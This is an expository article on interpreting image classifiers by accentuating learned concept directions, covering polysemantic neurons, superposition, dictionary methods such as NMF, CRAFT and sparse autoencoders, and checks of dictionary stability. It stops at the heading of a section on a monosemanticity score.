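# Accentuating learned concept directions instead of single neurons in image classifiers

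## Neurons, concept directions and accentuated images

Feature accentuation is a technique for finding what a part of an image classifier responds to. It starts from a photograph and alters it in small steps so that the chosen part responds more strongly, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Whatever grew sharper or changed shape between the two pictures is a clue to what the network had detected. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues introduced the method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024), mostly using InceptionV1, a much-studied network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

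The chosen part can be a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Several methods now exist for learning directions from a network's activity. Interest in directions comes from a long-standing problem with single neurons, some of which respond to several unrelated things. An image made to excite such a neuron may be a confusing mixture of those things or show only one of them.

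### Activation vectors and directions

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which outputs numbers. In a convolutional network, these numbers are arranged on a grid that corresponds roughly to places in the picture. The list of numbers at each grid position is called an activation vector. As *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains, the same neurons run on every patch of the previous layer, so a single image yields many activation vectors per layer. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector. In a convolutional network, this means one channel, repeated at every position.

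Vision transformers, the other common design, divide the picture into square patches and carry one activation vector per patch from layer to layer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. Researchers often also want one vector for the whole image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes using the summary vector that some transformers provide, or averaging the patch vectors for those that don't. A direction learned from patch vectors can pick out something local, like an ear, whereas whole-image vectors mix the ear with everything around it.

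A direction v is a list of numbers of the same length as the activation vector. Hamblin and colleagues define its detector as

f_v(x) = f_l(x) · v

where x is the image, f_l(x) is the activation vector at layer l, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If v has a 1 in the fifth place and 0 everywhere else, the detector returns the fifth number of the activation vector, which is the fifth neuron. So a neuron is a direction too, one that happens to lie along an axis, and a method that works from f_v can take either. A concept direction is a direction from a learned dictionary, a set of directions whose sparse or non-negative combinations approximately rebuild the layer's activation vectors. Its name is a little hopeful, since it is only a candidate for a single visual concept.

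An early experiment seems to count against studying directions that don't align with single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with rotated combinations of themselves. The further they rotated, the fewer interpretable units they found, so the neurons of that layer are not an arbitrary choice of axes. The scoring relied on a fixed list of human-labelled concepts, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that matching a listed concept is not the same as being interpretable. Still, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also found that random directions often seemed meaningful to them, but less often than neurons did.

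These results concern random directions, though, and a direction found by searching may be more interpretable than a neuron. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features*, Klindt and colleagues (2023) report finding such directions, not aligned with any single neuron, in both deep image models and recordings from the visual cortex.

### Neurons that mix unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image content. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

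According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, researchers have tested whether neurons that respond to both cats and cars detect a property the two share, such as sleekness. A neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the researchers found that only cats and cars excited these neurons.

A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has one neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, and another that responds to many kinds of ball. The images for each neuron look quite different, but a person can say in a word or two what they share. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on human vocabulary. A neuron that responded to a single coherent property people have no word for would also look like a mixture.

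A common explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not at right angles to one another. A feature here is any property of the image that the network represents. Olah and colleagues describe a case where superposition seems to arise between two layers of InceptionV1. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels low down and windows higher up. The next layer has no pure car detector of this sort, and the car information is instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

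This saves neurons, and a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Many concepts can share neurons this way because a space with n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, however. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "cat" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6), with negative values allowed. The first neuron's activation is 0.6 for a cat and 0.8 for a car, so it looks polysemantic. But a detector for the cat direction gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for the cat and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for the car. The layer has room for both features because their directions are orthogonal, even though neither lines up with a single neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this a trivial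 kind of distributed representation and distinguishes it from superposition. If the layer had to store a third feature, the three directions could not all be orthogonal, so at least one detector would respond partly to another feature.

Polysemanticity can also arise in other ways. AISafety.info points to work on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which a network's random initial weights can leave a constant fraction of its neurons polysemantic, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons. The computation itself may also require mixing. For example, a network can multiply two quantities x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 and subtracting (x − y)²/4. A neuron that helps compute the first term will respond to both x and y, even though there are only two quantities to represent.

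The cause determines which remedy could work. If the features merely sit at an angle to the neuron axes, rotating the axes is enough. If they are in superposition, the dictionary needs more directions than the layer has neurons. If the network doesn't store a concept as a direction, no dictionary of single directions will capture it fully. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several papers arguing that some concepts occupy multidimensional subspaces, interact with each other, or can't be separated linearly.

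Some evidence suggests that directions are a reasonable first guess for images. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer a generated picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. The same held for real photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the agreement was statistically significant in the network's vectors (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is a small test of whether concepts combine by addition, and it doesn't show which directions a dictionary should contain.

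### Three kinds of picture

The simplest way to see what a neuron or direction responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that give the highest scores. These top-activating examples are real and often varied, but each photograph contains many things, and the viewer has to guess which of them produced the high score.

Feature visualization avoids the guessing by building a picture from noise. It usually does this by gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to the image would raise a target score and makes that change. The score is a single number computed from the neuron or direction, in the simplest case the detector's output. Because the picture starts as noise, anything that takes shape in it helped to raise the score or came from the rules that keep the image free of high-frequency noise.

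*Feature Visualization* gives an example of how the two kinds of evidence can be used to correct each other. A synthesised image for one neuron seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure had to produce several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron was responding to fur texture instead. The photographs supported this, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur.

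But a picture made from noise shows an extreme case, and it can be hard to connect with any particular photograph. It may also excite the neuron in an unnatural way, since Hamblin and colleagues point to earlier findings that such images produce patterns in the intermediate layers quite unlike those produced by natural images. To explain a network's response to a given photograph, people have mostly used heatmaps, which colour the regions that contributed to the response but don't show what the network detected there. For example, a photograph of an iguana raises InceptionV1's scores for several classes besides the right one, including terrapin. A heatmap for terrapin marks regions of the picture, but the viewer still can't tell what in those regions raised the score.

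Accentuation runs gradient ascent from the iguana photograph itself (the seed image). The penalty compares the altered image with the seed image in an early layer of the network rather than pixel by pixel. When this works, the background stays the same and the parts of the animal that already resembled a terrapin look more like one. The same procedure can help explain the network's mistakes. Hamblin and colleagues show a barber shop that the network had classified as a truck, and accentuating "truck" suggests that the network had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of a truck.

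Earlier methods also started from a real image, but on ordinary networks they tended either to fill the picture with hallucinated detail or to change it too slightly for anyone to see. Getting convincing results required either a network specially trained to resist adversarial changes or a second, generative model to keep the picture realistic. The 2024 method needs neither. Because it uses no generative model, a detail that appears in the image, such as a whisker, cannot have been added by one.

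Accentuation can still mislead. Hamblin and colleagues also accentuated the iguana towards the classes that the photograph inhibited most, including school bus, and the image changed a great deal. An observer could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. Conversely, an image that already shows a feature perfectly barely changes, because there is nothing left to exaggerate. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature was in the original image, so Hamblin and colleagues add a heatmap-based mask that reveals the accentuated picture only in regions that are important to the target relative to many other images.

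### From a mixed neuron to its concept directions

Some neurons, such as neuron 55, respond to several things. A dictionary learned for layer mixed4e might instead contain one direction for cat faces and another for the fronts of cars. Does accentuating such directions in real images show these things separately, and more clearly than accentuating the neuron does?

Comparing the directions with a single picture of the neuron would be too weak a test, because the seed image already separates some of the concepts the neuron responds to. Even without a dictionary, accentuating neuron 55 may well bring out the face in a photograph of a cat and the bonnet in a photograph of a car. Directions are useful only if they add something to that. They might do so in a photograph with both a cat and a car, where accentuating the neuron could bring out either one, or in a photograph where the neuron fires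 and nobody can see why.

Hamblin and colleagues write that their method applies to arbitrary directions, including those that dictionary methods find. The formula for f_v supports this, since it doesn't require v to lie along an axis. But their experiments were narrower, using class scores as targets to test whether the network processes accentuated images naturally, and 50 single neurons in the experiment with human participants, which found a modest advantage for accentuation. So the procedure will run on a concept direction, but there are three ways it could fail to help anyone understand the network better.

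The direction might not be a stable part of the model. Dictionaries are learned, and if a second run on the same layer returns different directions, an attractive picture of one of them may reflect the run more than the network. Sparse autoencoders are one of the main tools for learning a dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence on how interpretable sparse autoencoder directions are inconclusive. Some of the studies they cite find such directions clearer than neurons, and others find them fragile and unstable.

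Even if the direction is stable, the picture might not reflect how the model works. Gradient ascent can raise the score through patterns that occur in no photograph, or through combinations of intermediate activity that no photograph produces. A realistic appearance doesn't rule this out, since the image of the iguana partway through changing into a school bus can also look convincing.

People might learn nothing true from a picture even if it is faithful to the network. They may find it vivid and confidently name the direction, yet be no better at predicting when it will respond. Colin and colleagues test whether an observer can predict where in a new image a feature will respond, and whether the observer can accurately describe what it represents. Someone could pass the first test and fail the second by learning that a direction tends to respond near the bottom edge of vehicles, but being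 wrong about whether it detects tyres or the shadow under the car.

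## Extracting concept directions from a layer

To extract concept directions, a researcher picks a layer, runs many images through the network up to that layer, and stacks the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A. A row may come from a whole image, a crop, a grid position or a patch. With n rows and p neurons, A is an n × p matrix. The researcher then looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

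A ≈ ZD

The dictionary D has m rows, and each row is a direction with p entries. Z is an n × m matrix of codes, in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount of direction j in the i-th activation vector. "Close" usually means that the sum of squared differences between A and ZD is small.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and a cat face produces the activation vector (1, 1, 0) while a car front produces (1, 0, 1). The first neuron responds to both. A crop with a large cat face gives (2, 2, 0), a crop with a larger car front gives (3, 0, 3), and a crop with a small one of each gives (2, 1, 1). The first neuron's values are 2, 3 and 2, which don't distinguish the cat crop from the mixed one. But if the rows of D are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the codes are (2, 0) for the cat crop, (0, 3) for the car crop and (1, 1) for the mixed crop, so the first column of Z tracks cats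 and the second tracks cars.

Other dictionaries fit just as well. The directions (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), which are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", also rebuild all three crops without error. In general, any reversible mixing of the directions can be offset by changing the codes. The researcher therefore has to add constraints to single out one dictionary, because the data alone are not enough.

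### What the constraints do to the directions

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main methods for finding concepts all solve this factorisation and differ only in their constraints.

K-means clustering represents each activation vector by exactly one direction, with a code of 1. Each direction is the average of a cluster. With two clusters, the toy example's mixed crop is grouped with the cat crop, which is closer to it than the car crop is. The "cat" direction becomes (2, 1.5, 0.5), which includes some of the car concept. The rebuilt vectors stay close to real ones because each is an average of real vectors, but the method can't describe an image as a combination of concepts.

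Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of directions, but it requires the directions to be at right angles. The toy example's cat and car directions have a dot product of 1, so PCA could never return both. PCA also finds directions along which the data vary, so it may miss a dog's head if every image in the collection contains one. Because it allows negative numbers, it can produce activation vectors that the layer never could, such as vectors with negative values after a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero).

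Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D. This rules out "cat minus car", and in the toy example it leaves only the cat and car directions, though their lengths can vary. If a direction contained both cat and car, no other direction could subtract the car to rebuild the pure cat crop. Because nothing can be subtracted, NMF tends to find parts that add up to an image. However, real data rarely include such pure examples, and the solution is generally not unique.

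NMF requires activation vectors with no negative entries, such as those from ReLU layers. It could not have found the car direction (0.8, −0.6) in the previous section's two-neuron example. It also can't be applied directly to the vectors passed between layers of a vision transformer, which contain both positive and negative entries.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, and the order was the same on two other networks. The share of codes equal to zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for K-means. NMF's codes were therefore much sparser than PCA's, with only slightly higher error. But even PCA's error was large, which means that a small dictionary of any kind left a good part of the layer's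 activity unreconstructed.

### CRAFT, from photographs to named candidates

Hamblin and colleagues name *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) as a source of concept directions for accentuation. *CRAFT* applies NMF to the images of one class at a time, for example the class "chain saw" in a version of ResNet50.

The first step is to collect photographs that the network classifies as chain saws, whatever their labels. Choosing only correctly classified images would hide the network's mistakes, which are part of the behaviour being studied. Suppose there are 1,000 such photographs.

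CRAFT next takes rectangular crops from each photograph and enlarges them to the network's input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut out segments and filled the space around them with a constant value, which could itself affect the activations. Training for modern networks usually includes crops, so CRAFT's inputs are closer to the training data than ACE's. Ten crops per photograph would give 10,000 crops.

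The network turns each crop into one activation vector by averaging over the grid positions. In ResNet50's last layer before the classifier, this vector has 2,048 entries, so A is 10,000 × 2,048. Fel and colleagues use 25 directions in all their experiments. This makes Z 10,000 × 25 and D 25 × 2,048, so together they approximate the 20 million entries of A with about 300,000.

Finding the best Z and D together is computationally hard, but with either one held fixed, finding the other is a standard problem in which every local minimum is a global one. The algorithm alternates between the two until the error stops falling. It may end in a local minimum of the joint problem, so another run could return somewhat different directions. For a new photograph, the researcher keeps D fixed and solves only for the 25 codes.

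To name a direction, the researcher sorts its column of Z and looks at the crops with the highest codes. For "chain saw", the most important directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four show that the network's "chain saw" activity also includes the person holding the saw and the place where people use it, which a researcher studying only labelled saw parts would have missed. The names are human guesses, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some directions are hard to label and that labelling can lead to confirmation bias.

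#### Going back to an earlier layer

The top crops for some directions have no obvious common theme. One possible reason is that a classifier's representations of images in the same class gradually become more alike toward the output, because the last layer only needs to separate the classes. Concepts that were separate in an earlier layer may have blended in a later one.

CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for the puzzling direction and factorises their activation vectors at an earlier layer. In the example, this is 1,000 crops, so if the earlier layer has 1,024 neurons, the new A is 1,000 × 1,024. The resulting sub-concepts are directions in the earlier layer, so accentuating them requires targeting that layer.

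Fel and colleagues tested this with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts scored 70% for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.18). The others scored 61% and 67% (p = 0.043). Asked whether a crop fitted better with a concept or its sub-concept, about three quarters of each group chose the sub-concept. People thus found both levels fairly coherent, and going back a layer helped modestly.

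#### How much each direction matters

A coherent concept might play no part in the classification. To measure its influence, CRAFT multiplies each of the codes by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score Y. It repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of direction j is

S_j = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except M_j)] / Var(Y)

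where M_j is the random multiplier for direction j. The numerator is the variation in the score that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is held fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, for example, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index also counts the effects a direction has only in combination with others.

An older score, TCAV, uses the gradient of the class score along a direction, and gradients in large networks are noisy. Fel and colleagues compared TCAV with Sobol indices by removing or adding concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images. The class score changed faster when the order came from Sobol indices. However, the Sobol calculation starts from the rebuilt activation vector ZD, so it doesn't measure the influence of anything the factorisation left out.

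### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the factorisation but computes the codes with a small trained network. For an activation vector a, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ((a − b)E + c)

â = zD + b

where E is a p × m matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many codes to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that â is close to a for a large collection of activation vectors. The entries of D can be negative, so SAEs work on vision transformers. An SAE also usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis calls for. CRAFT gets there only by adding up classes: 25 directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 25,000, but no single factorisation had to tell all of them apart.

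The variants differ mainly in how they make the codes sparse.

#### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest variant uses ReLU for σ and minimises

‖a − â‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

where β sets how strongly training favours small codes. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could halve the codes and double the directions, lowering the penalty without making anything sparser. The penalty also has a side effect: it shrinks the codes of concepts that really are present. Gated SAEs avoid this by deciding separately whether a direction is active and how strong it is.

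Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained ReLU SAEs with 24,576 directions on patch vectors from two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. One CLIP direction responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest match to the Brazil direction in DINOv2 also responded to Brazilian images, but its top-activating examples in ImageNet were lamps. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that an SAE can find such directions but not how often it does.

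The lamps also show that a researcher who had looked only at pictures of Brazil would have given that DINOv2 direction the wrong name.

#### TopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses the number of active directions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this variant more broadly than the other studies here, covering every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. The researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer without knowing which showed SAE directions and which showed neurons, and 16 people from outside the field did a similar task. Both groups judged the directions clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every depth. The visualisations were real images with the most active patches marked, so the result is evidence for learned directions but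 not for accentuated pictures of them.

The drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of active directions, k, for a patch of blue sky as for a patch full of detail. Researchers also can't freely change k after training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that reconstruction can get worse when a TopK SAE uses more active directions than it did in training, apparently because the dictionary has adapted to sums of exactly k directions.

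#### Matching pursuit

ReLU and TopK SAEs compute all the codes in one pass, which can produce false codes when directions overlap. In the toy layer, the cat and car directions scaled to length 1 are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). The pure cat crop (2, 2, 0) has a dot product of 2.83 with the first and 1.41 with the second. An encoder that used these dot products as codes would give the crop a car code of 1.41, even though it contains no car. A trained encoder can learn weights and offsets that suppress the false code, but this becomes harder as more directions overlap.

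Matching pursuit, an older algorithm that Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built into an SAE called MP-SAE, finds the codes one by one:

1. Subtract the offset b from the activation vector. The result is the first residual.
2. Find the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, and use that dot product as its code.
3. Subtract the code times the direction from the residual.
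4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

For the cat crop, the algorithm picks the cat direction, the residual drops to zero, and the car code stays at zero. Each extra round lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, so a researcher can choose the number of rounds after training or stop at a desired error.

But matching pursuit is greedy. The mixed crop (2, 1, 1) contains equal amounts of cat and car, so both codes should be 1.41. Matching pursuit instead gives 2.12 to whichever direction it picks first and only 1.06 to the other, because the first code includes the overlap between the two directions.

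Costa and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits, with 1,000 directions and 10 active at a time. The ReLU dictionary consisted mostly of whole digits and the TopK dictionary of pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both, and its encodings tended to start with a digit-like shape and then add strokes to refine it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports that MP-SAE rebuilt activation vectors better than the other variants at the same sparsity on the final layers of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, with 25 times as many directions as neurons.

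This may not make MP-SAE a better source of directions to accentuate. Its dictionary as a whole contained more overlapping directions than the others, although the ones it selected together for a given image overlapped less. When two directions overlap strongly, changing an image to raise one's score tends to raise the other's, and the picture may not show how they differ. Better reconstruction also doesn't imply clearer concepts, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual quality measures for SAEs don't correlate with one another.

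The choice among the single-pass variants may matter less. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on whole-image vectors, over a wide range of sparsity settings and with 8, 16 or 32 times as many directions as neurons. On DINOv2, reconstruction error fell similarly for all three variants and all three sizes, and the variant made little difference to how well a classifier could use the codes.

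### Choosing the layer and the images

Directions from early layers mostly detect simple visual patterns, and those from later layers detect objects and their parts. In the first layer of the vision transformer studied in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, one direction detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a single patch. A few layers later, another detected the foreheads of many different animals. People had the most trouble interpreting the middle layers, where directions responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

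Olson and colleagues report almost the opposite, that their SAEs showed little activity in early layers. The two findings probably don't conflict, because they used the transformer's summary vector for the whole image, which may contain little about the image until later layers have added information from the patches. A researcher who wants early features should therefore use patch vectors.

Whole-image vectors are better suited to broad categories. In layer 36 of a 40-layer DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found 90 directions that each responded to several ImageNet classes and exactly covered a category such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Over all layers, 479 SAE directions covered a category almost completely, compared with 6 random directions and no neurons. Those 479 are only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 SAE directions, but many of the rest may represent textures,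 parts or scenes, which this test would not detect.

Patch vectors also make the matrix much larger. A thousand images with 196 patches each give 196,000 rows. To measure how much of a concept a whole image contains, Chiaburu and colleagues take the highest code among its patches, because an average would understate a concept that fills only a few patches, such as a small bird in one corner. CRAFT's crops fall in between, since each gives a single vector but covers only part of the photograph. Fel and colleagues argue that averaging within a crop also keeps the method from treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts, which they say an earlier method did.

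Whether to use one class or the whole dataset depends on the question. If the question is why a network classifies certain photographs as chain saws, a dictionary of 25 directions from those photographs is small enough to inspect completely, and Sobol indices rank the directions by their effect on that class. But the factorisation needs enough images from the class, and learning a separate dictionary for each class doesn't show which directions the classes share.

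To study a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the dictionary has to be learned from images of both. If it is learned only from cat photographs, nothing forces the method to separate cats from cars, and the neuron could look like a good cat detector. This favors learning the dictionary from the whole dataset, or at least from all the images that excite the neuron.

### Choosing the number of directions and the sparsity

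A dictionary with too few directions merges concepts. If the toy dictionary is limited to one direction, the direction with the smallest error is proportional to (1, 0.31, 0.69), which is 0.31 times the cat direction plus 0.69 times the car direction. The car has the larger share only because the car crop had the strongest activations. This direction is as mixed as the original neuron, so accentuating it would be no improvement.

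Extracting too many directions can produce extra ones that duplicate or subdivide others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated, split, absorbed and dead features among the known failures of SAEs. Splitting replaces one general direction with several specialised ones, such as cat faces turned left and cat faces turned right. Each may be easy to interpret, but a researcher who accentuates only one of them will get too narrow an idea of what the layer represents.

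Sparsity can also make a dictionary store combinations of concepts. In the toy example, the mixed crop needs a cat code and a car code of 1.41 each, so its L1 penalty is 2.83. A third direction along (2, 1, 1) would reconstruct the crop with a single code of 2.45. The lower penalty favors adding a "cat with car" direction during training, even though the layer contains nothing new. In real photographs, things that often appear together, like a chain saw and a pair of jeans, could similarly end up in one direction.

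Absorption is a related problem for concepts at different levels of generality. A terrier is also a dog, so the activation vector for an image of a terrier might need both a "dog" code and a "terrier" code. An SAE can use one code instead of two by mixing the dog direction into the terrier direction. The "dog" code then no longer activates for terriers, and accentuating "terrier" would presumably also bring out features common to all dogs.

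*From Flat to Hierarchical* describes a test of this on artificial data with 20 known concepts: 11 general ones, three of which had three special cases each. ReLU SAEs and a variant of TopK both mixed special cases with their general concept. MP-SAE recovered the structure, but did worse when the special cases overlapped too much. The general and special concepts were at right angles in these data, which suits matching pursuit, so MP-SAE may not have the same advantage on a real network.

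Researchers have no agreed rule for setting an SAE's size and sparsity. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tried a range of values and kept SAEs that left less than 15% of the variation in the activation vectors unexplained. This threshold guards against a dictionary that is too small or too sparse, but not against splitting, because extra directions usually reduce the error. The right sparsity also depends on the network. When Olson and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes, very sparse codes reduced accuracy for CLIP, while a wide range of settings worked for DINOv2.

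A dead entry is a direction whose code is zero for every image. In a ReLU SAE, the reconstruction error provides no training signal to revive a dead entry. Olson and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training to reduce the number of dead entries, and other researchers add a loss term to reactivate inactive directions. A dead entry that remains can mislead anyone making pictures, because gradient ascent can still raise a score along its row of D and produce an image, even though no photograph in the collection activated it.

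## Checking a direction before accentuating it

Gradient ascent uses only the direction v from the dictionary, so it would work equally well with any other vector. If g is the gradient of the score f_v(x) with respect to the pixels, adding a small multiple εg to the image raises the score by about ε‖g‖². This increase is positive unless the gradient is zero, which should be rare for any v. Gradient ascent will therefore produce an image with a higher score whether v is a random direction, a mixture of two concepts or a direction that the network really uses.

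The accentuated image may also look convincing whatever the direction. In the toy layer, the direction (2, 1, 1) is "cat plus car". Adding one unit of either the cat vector (1, 1, 0) or the car vector (1, 0, 1) to the layer's activity raises the direction's score by 3. In a photograph of a cat, sharpening the cat is probably a smaller change than adding a car, so the accentuated picture would show a crisper cat and suggest a cat detector. Accentuating the same direction in a photograph of a car would suggest a car detector just as clearly.

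*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds that a direction unrelated to the layer's real activation vectors may not engage any meaningful mechanism in the network. Evidence that a direction is a unit of the model therefore has to come from something other than its picture. The first check requires a second training run but no human judges.

### Training the dictionary again

The researcher trains the same kind of dictionary on the same activation vectors with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights, which has nothing to do with the seed image). If both dictionaries have m directions of length 1, their stability is

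stability(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/m) Σ_j d_j · d′_π(j)

For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest average cosine. The published formula also allows a direction to match its exact opposite, which is undesirable when making pictures.

Suppose the first run on the toy layer returns cat and car, and the second returns car and "cat plus car". The two car directions match with a cosine of 1, which leaves the cat direction to pair with the mixture at a cosine of 0.87. The average is 0.93, even though the second run has no separate cat direction. Mismatched pairs usually have lower cosines in real layers, because random directions in a space of 768 neurons typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. But the average can still hide the loss of one direction.

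Fel and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary four times, changing only the random seed. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 directions. R² is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the dictionary reproduces:

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

where Â is the reconstruction and Ā repeats the average activation vector in every row. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Distance from data is 1 minus the cosine between a direction and the nearest real activation vector, averaged over the dictionary. Coherence is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the same dictionary. JumpReLU is a ReLU variant with a threshold, and the two NMF variants accept negative activations.

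| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from data | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The SAEs that reconstruct best are the least stable. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return in another run and half are new. It could also mean that most directions return, but only approximately. The best-matched pair of TopK directions had a cosine of 0.99, so at least one direction returns almost exactly. The important match is the one for the direction to be accentuated. In one example, the second most important direction for "rabbit" had no match with a cosine above 0.58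 in another run.

Cosines are only meaningful when both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares SAE directions across layers and training stages by measuring whether two directions rank the same images in a similar order. This is also a useful second check within one layer, since two directions with a moderate cosine may still pick out the same images.

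#### Tying the directions to real activations

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE makes each one a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patch vectors would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first reduced them with K-means to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The relaxed version in the table sets

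D = WC + Λ

where W holds the weights and Λ is a small learned correction with a limit on its size. Compared with the TopK SAE, this raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 at almost no cost in R².

Part of that gain may come from runs sharing a starting point. In the published code, W starts as an identity matrix, so each direction begins at one of the cluster centres. Two runs with the same centres therefore begin with the same dictionary, and may agree more as a result. A stricter test would recompute the centres from different images for each run. The high coherence is also a drawback, because overlapping directions are hard to tell apart in pictures.

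Stability is also weak evidence that a direction is a single concept. PCA returns essentially the same directions every time, including mixtures like "cat plus car". Fel and colleagues therefore ran two tests in which they knew some of the right answers.

The first test measured how well each dictionary recovered the directions that the classifier's final layer uses to score each class. The score is the similarity between each class's direction and the closest dictionary entry, averaged over all classes. With about 32,000 directions, the TopK SAE scored 0.31 on ResNet50 and 0.29 on a vision transformer, and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.62 and 0.50. Even the better dictionary recovered the class directions only roughly.

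The second test used collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. The dictionary had as many directions as the set had objects, and the test checked whether any direction's code could be used to detect a given object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.81 for TopK and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The 0.81 is weak because, if the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

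### Scoring interpretability

A direction that reappears after retraining may still mean nothing to a person. R² does little to reveal this, because mixed directions can reconstruct a layer just as well. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of directions in the dictionary, which may not include the one being accentuated. It is more useful to check how similar that direction is to its own nearest neighbour.

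#### The Monosemanticity Score

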